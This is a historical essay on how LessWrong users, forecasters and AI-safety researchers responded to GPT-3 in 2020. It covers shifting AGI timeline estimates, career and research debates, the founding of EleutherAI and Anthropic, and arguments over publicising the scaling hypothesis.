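LessWrong users thought Alex Irpan had shortened his AI timelines too little. In the discussion *Alex Irpan my AI timelines have sped up*, one found it odd that he gave the next 15 years a 10% chance and the following ten years 40%, a sixfold jump in the yearly rate. Another expected a dollar to buy 20 to 100 times as much compute by 2035 and training budgets to grow a thousandfold, and couldn't see how Irpan could credit compute with 65% of progress and still arrive at only 10%.

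The discussion led to *Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020), in which LessWrong users posted their own probability distributions. On 1 September, the average of these, weighted by votes, had a median of June 2047, two years later than Irpan's. Several users also said how likely they thought it was that existing methods would lead to AGI more or less directly, which is close to asking about the strong scaling hypothesis:

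- Kokotajlo gave it 30%.
- Ethan Perez, a machine-learning researcher, gave it 25%.
- Ben Pace, who helped to run LessWrong, first gave it 10% and then 20%.
- Another user gave it 5%, with something like GPT-6 as the AGI.

Perez got his 25% figure by multiplying three guesses: a 3/4 chance that scaling would produce human-level language ability, a 2/3 chance that people could then add vision, and a 1/2 chance that they could add the ability to act in the world. If all three worked, he expected AGI between 2024 and 2037. So even in this group, the strong hypothesis seemed less likely than not. But a 25% chance of AGI within 17 years is a good reason to change plans, even for someone who doesn't believe the hypothesis.

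Kokotajlo's main opponent in the thread was a user called SDM, who gave AGI a 5% chance before 2030 against Kokotajlo's 39%. Kokotajlo extrapolated from the growth of compute that a GPT-5 about a thousand times larger would arrive within three years and be human-level at almost all text tasks. SDM accepted that this could happen but didn't think such a model would be AGI, because long-term planning and the discovery of new kinds of action were separate problems that a larger text predictor wouldn't solve. A third user suggested a bet of $78 against $22, and SDM was willing, but Kokotajlo pointed out that if he won, he would either be dead or have little need of the money.

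SDM was right that text prediction alone would not teach models to plan, and labs later had to add reinforcement learning and tools. But he expected the remaining breakthroughs to take about three more decades, and models were doing day-long software projects within six years.

A smaller thread, *10/50/90% chance of GPT-N Transformative AI?*, was more extreme. Posted on 9 August, it cited orthonormal's suggestion that GPT-6 or GPT-7 might be transformative, along with Jones's overhang post. One answer gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2021, 50% by 2022 and 90% by 2025. In its scenario, Google would release a model 100 times larger by the end of 2020, governments would join the race in 2021, and researchers would use each model to design the next.

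Another user objected that a 90% chance by 2025 left less than 10% for everything that could go wrong, including engineering problems, a chip shortage, a war, or the scaling hypothesis being false. This user gave the hypothesis itself only about a 50% chance of being true. The forecaster replied that the dates depended on GPT-6 or GPT-7 being enough and on somebody building the first hundredfold larger model within months. The forecast looks absurd without those conditions, but nobody built the larger model in that time, so the forecast was never tested.

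Cotra's forecast for the foundation Open Philanthropy was probably the one that mattered most to people who fund AI safety. Her 2020 report estimated about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median arrival date of about 2050, according to *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022). She did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020, so GPT-3 came out near the end of it. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040.

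### Forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus asked when a weak form of AGI would arrive, defined as a single system that could pass a Turing test, do well on a test of common sense and on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn an old Atari game. Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) puts the arrival date forecast in July 2023 about 25 years earlier than the one forecast in early 2020. The middle three rows come from users who reviewed the record in spring 2022.

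| Date | Community's forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Early 2020 | About 2051 |
| August 2020 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| Spring 2022 | 2036 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 |

The forecast date moved 19 years earlier between early 2020 and that August, when people were debating GPT-3. By October 2021 it had moved back about 15 years, although nothing published in the meantime had counted against scaling. One user suggested that people were disappointed that no GPT-4 had appeared. Such a large reversal after a year without a bigger model suggests that GPT-3 and the essays had not lastingly convinced these forecasters that existing methods were enough.

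When the forecast dropped again in 2022, about 60 people had joined the question within a few days, increasing the number of forecasters by roughly a fifth. Part of the drop may therefore have come from newcomers rather than existing forecasters changing their minds. Few of the forecasters worked on AI safety, so the site is at best a rough guide to what people in that field believed.

### Careers

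Jones changed careers because of GPT-3, and nine months later he wrote that he was the only person he knew who had done so. This surprised him because he thought the people around him should have been primed to react the same way. He published research on scaling laws for board games in 2021 and later joined Anthropic.

One person's acquaintances are a small sample, and moving into a new field usually takes longer than nine months. Some people may also have kept quiet. A later commenter under his post knew engineers who trained models with more than 10 billion parameters and expected AGI in five to ten years. The commenter complained that LessWrong discussed such views far too little given how many people held them. Still, people shifted their median forecasts by ten years much more readily than they left their jobs.

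In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that there would be no fire alarm for AGI, meaning no event after which everyone would agree that it was time to act. A commenter under Jones's post thought the world was lucky to have a language model as its fire alarm instead of something worse, but admitted that this didn't help with sleeping at night. Two years later, by contrast, a reader of Cotra's update listed GPT-3 among the warning shots that people had not reacted to.

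### Research

The same commenter complained that much AI safety work would help make a hypothetical kind of AI safe, not the "prosaic" kind that companies were building. Prosaic AI is built with existing methods, without new insights into how intelligence works. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had spent years on the mathematics of idealised agents that had little in common with a transformer. The commenter granted that researchers had reasons to prepare for the worst case, in which a program rapidly improves itself, and that such work can look wasteful because the worst case hasn't happened.

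One commenter imagined a small organisation in 2010 that worked only on making larger versions of that year's AI safe. Its early results would mostly have led nowhere, but they might have attracted talent and money that it could then have put into deep learning. It might also have become a laughing stock by 2015 and discredited the whole field. The worst case was a repeat of what happened in nanotechnology, where, in this commenter's telling, established academics pushed out the field's founder, Eric Drexler, once government money was available. Another commenter thought such a group could at least have built datasets of human preferences, which almost every approach to AI safety needs but which hardly existed.

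Another user listed reasons for a researcher to carry on as before even after taking GPT-3 seriously:

- The researcher may think prosaic AI is so hard to make safe that work is only useful if AGI comes later and by another route.
- Switching may cut productivity for a long time, say to 0.6 of what it was.
- The researcher may simply think prosaic AGI is unlikely.
- There may be no well-defined projects to join.

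The second reason can be put into numbers. Suppose that work on each kind of AI is equally valuable if that kind arrives, and worthless otherwise. If p is the probability that AGI will be prosaic, switching is worthwhile only if 0.6p is greater than 1 − p, which means p must be above 62.5%. The users who gave figures in the forecasting thread put p between 5% and 30%, so by this rule none of them should have switched. But the rule leaves out two reasons to switch. Prosaic AGI would come sooner, which makes the work more urgent, and so few people were studying it that one more would have added a lot.

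John Wentworth, an independent researcher, gave one of the first arguments for why GPT-3 itself raised a safety problem. His LessWrong post *Alignment As A Bottleneck To Usefulness Of GPT-3* appeared on 21 July 2020, in the week before orthonormal's and Jones's posts. Wentworth separated alignment, which means getting an AI to do what people want, from capability. For a given prompt, he judged capability by how closely GPT-3's continuation resembles what people would write, and alignment by whether human writing that begins with the prompt would be likely to contain what the user wants.

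On this definition, everyone who experimented with prompts that summer was working on alignment in a small way. Wentworth expected capability to remain the main limit for a while, but making the model larger was a clear way to improve it. There was no comparable method for improving alignment. Alignment would also get harder as models improved, because nobody knew what prompt would get a system that imitates people to do something no person can.

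One commenter thought Wentworth had relabelled an ordinary engineering problem. Most machine learning, the commenter argued, consists of giving a model examples of what you want, and OpenAI could offer a better interface after a few months' dedicated work. The commenter also thought the arguments had conveniently shifted, since writers on AI risk used to say that human values were too complicated for a machine to pick up, and GPT-3 seemed to be picking up a good deal about them. Wentworth answered that a good enough model of the world would contain human values somewhere, however complicated they were. The difficulty was that people would still have to point to them, and better prediction wouldn't do that.

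OpenAI's InstructGPT settled part of this less than two years later. The commenter was right that training on examples and ratings would fix most of the trouble with prompts, though it took longer than a few months. Wentworth was right that making the model larger would not fix it, and that alignment would be worth a lot of money, since users preferred a small aligned model to a large unaligned one. His harder problem, how to direct a system that knows more than the people rating its answers, is still unsolved.

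Some people became less worried. The post *Is GPT-3 the death of the paperclip maximizer?* challenged a well-known thought experiment in which an AI with a badly chosen goal turns the world into paperclips because it doesn't understand what people meant. Its author saw the progress leading up to GPT-3 as a strong indication that this particular disaster would not be hard to avoid, because such models learn so much about human psychology and intentions. The usual reply, which Mati Roy repeated in the forecasting thread, is that an AI can learn what humans want without wanting it too.

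### EleutherAI and Anthropic

EleutherAI was one of two new organisations that came out of the same events. It began in early July 2020 on the chat service Discord, when Connor Leahy half-jokingly proposed competing with OpenAI. He and the other volunteers wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3. They released models with 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters in 2021 and one with 20 billion in early 2022, all much smaller than GPT-3.

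Leahy gave safety as a reason for releasing large models. He argued in 2021 that researchers outside the big companies needed to study them directly, and that keeping a copy private would do little good once OpenAI had shown that such models worked. He accepted much of the case for scaling and concluded that people should release the models. Others who accepted it wanted to keep quiet about it, as the dispute over Gwern's comment shows.

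Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and started the company in 2021. They included Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish from the scaling-laws project, and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. When news of the departures broke, a LessWrong user asked whether they should change anyone's view of OpenAI. Someone replied that Amodei had led the GPT-3 project and clearly wasn't opposed to scaling.

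Dario Amodei told *Fortune* in 2023 that Anthropic's founders had believed two things more strongly than most of their colleagues at OpenAI: that models would keep improving with more compute, almost without limit, and that compute alone would not give them good values. Founders have an interest in telling a flattering story about why they left, but this one fits what they had been publishing. Scaling and safety were thus both motives for founding a company whose researchers now train some of the largest models. Whether its founding has made the world safer is disputed.

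### The argument over publicity

Gwern's long comment under Jones's post, on why Google and DeepMind had not copied GPT-3, was popular. One reader planned to share it on Reddit, Hacker News and various Discord servers. Another asked whether that was wise. This reader thought OpenAI was more altruistic than most AI labs and called the comment "essentially a persuasive essay for why other groups should compete with them."

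Jones replied that executives would hardly need the help. He said they could easily ask why a competitor had something they didn't, and he would have been surprised if the leaders of Google Brain and DeepMind weren't already fighting over that question. He was more puzzled that OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to outside users, which gave its rivals far better evidence than any comment could.

The sceptic answered that having an idea is not enough to change a company's direction. Any car maker could have concluded in the previous 15 years that the future was electric, the sceptic said, yet most had barely moved. Gwern agreed, adding that companies always assumed such a future was comfortably far off. By then Michael Nielsen, a physicist and science writer, had shared the comment on Twitter.

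Jones's defence is hard to reconcile with the comment he was defending. Gwern had argued that OpenAI's rivals lacked only conviction. If he was right, a persuasive essay would give them that conviction, and the reader had reason to worry.

The LessWrong editor who promoted Jones's post had worried about the same thing and discussed it with others first. When Jones asked what had settled it, the editor replied that talking openly about an overhang helps people coordinate, and that hiding one post would achieve little because many machine-learning researchers already held the view. The editor also thought the post contained more about safety than the next one on the subject probably would. Since it had already done well on Hacker News, the editor expected the recommendation to reach mostly people who were worried about AI, and thought they were the ones who needed to know.

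Later events support the editor's position, since ChatGPT, rather than anything on LessWrong, set off the race. DeepMind moved sooner with Gopher, but it already had the GPT-3 paper to draw on. There is also little sign of the hoped-for benefit, since the discussion led to no agreement between labs to slow down.

The worry affected what some people were willing to work on. *Just Pivot to AI*, a later post, says that any cool AI project used to carry an unacceptable risk of convincing even more people of the scaling hypothesis. The post drops this objection because "the secret is out".

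### Whether OpenAI was making things worse

On LessWrong that August, users also argued about whether OpenAI's work increased existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The main argument in favour of the work was that if a lab uses as much compute as it can afford now, it leaves less of an overhang, meaning unused compute that could allow a sudden jump later, so progress is faster but smoother. The objection was that this only helps if the speed-up ends before AGI, because if the lab reaches AGI during it, the world has had less time to prepare.

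The users also disagreed about what would happen without OpenAI. One thought the field was moving towards larger models anyway, since Nvidia and Microsoft had built theirs almost as an afterthought. Without OpenAI, this user argued, others would get there one paper at a time, "at best a handful of years" later. The user thought OpenAI would be the better owner of AGI, but didn't think it would make much difference to safety research whether OpenAI built it in 2024 or somebody else did in 2026.

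Gwern replied on 22 August that a few years decides who gets there first. It is also much of the time left for anyone with short timelines. He argued that the field needs either cheap compute or fanatical researchers, and that such researchers are rare, though OpenAI had them.

The dates of the later models suggest that GPT-3 had a lead of one to three years. But GPT-3 must have encouraged some of those models, so the field would probably have moved even more slowly without it. This supports the claim that OpenAI sped up progress, but it doesn't settle whether a slower start would have led to a more dangerous jump in capabilities.

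### What moved people

GPT-3, the essays about it and OpenAI's staff all pushed people toward the scaling hypothesis in the same few months. Most people who changed their minds had encountered at least two of these influences, and the dates make it possible to tell their effects apart in only a few cases.

The best evidence that the essays had an effect comes from the diary of the commenter who had complained about safety research. The commenter said that "AI anxiety" first appears in it on 3 June 2020, with a link to Gwern's May newsletter. That was six days after the GPT-3 paper and eight days before OpenAI announced public access, so neither the famous samples nor the July posts can have caused it. The thread asking for 10, 50 and 90% dates also clearly came out of the essays, since its author cites two of them. But the thread got only 24 points, and its most dramatic answer was conditional.

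Other people responded to the model itself. In a LessWrong discussion of what GPT-3 could do, one user cut the time in which they gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving from 40 years to ten. Another was impressed mainly by its Harry Potter parodies in different authors' styles, which had seemed to require some kind of reasoning. A third felt a surge of panic, then decided that GPT-3 was about what anyone should have expected after GPT-2 and that the mistake had been to underreact the year before. In the forecasting thread, one person had recorded a prediction after reading a *Vox* article about GPT-3, basing it mostly on a rule of thumb that a field which has gone 64 years without AGI has an even chance of going another 64.

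Not all readers of the essays shortened their timelines. SDM cited Gwern to argue against Kokotajlo, and interpreted Gwern as saying that a future GPT would be one important part of an AGI but not the whole of it. Gwern was still expanding the essay that summer, so it is also hard to know which version people had read.

Amodei, Sutskever and their colleagues at OpenAI believed in scaling before GPT-3 existed, and Gwern drew much of his material from their results and remarks. The essays therefore can't explain why Anthropic's founders believed in scaling. The essays' influence on EleutherAI is less clear, because Leahy's message came a month after Gwern's newsletter but about three weeks before the posts by orthonormal and Jones. Leahy had also tried to copy GPT-2 in 2019, so he hardly needed an essay to give him the idea.

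In the May 2022 retrospective, Gwern gives most of the credit to the samples, which by late 2020 had been impressing people for months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives Gwern a larger role. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, from 2024, he introduces Gwern as someone who deeply influenced the people building AGI. That may well be true of engineers who joined the labs later, but Patel was introducing a guest, and he doesn't say who changed their mind or when.

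Participants who updated their entries in the forecasting thread mostly moved to earlier dates, for mixed reasons. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2034 to 2030 within about a year, even though he had become more aware of how hard scaling up would be, because the largest jumps would require new chip factories. A forecaster who had started at 2079 moved to about 2060, partly because massive investment now seemed realistic. Another ended up at about 2045, later than his 2019 estimate of 2040, because Cotra's report had led him to expect a longer wait.

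Cotra said she changed her forecast in 2022 mostly because of further thinking and conversations, rather than events. Critics have since wondered whether forecasters like her were following the mood of the people around them. Scott Alexander looked into this and doubted it in her case, because her largest error came from relying on the only study then available of how fast algorithms improve.

Roy is the only participant who attributes his changed forecast to the scaling hypothesis. In 2020 he estimated a 21% chance that AI able to beat every living person at every task would arrive before 2100. In March 2022 somebody talked to him about the hypothesis for many hours, and afterward he saw a path to AGI by 2040. In a later update, he gave it a 72% chance of arriving before 2070.
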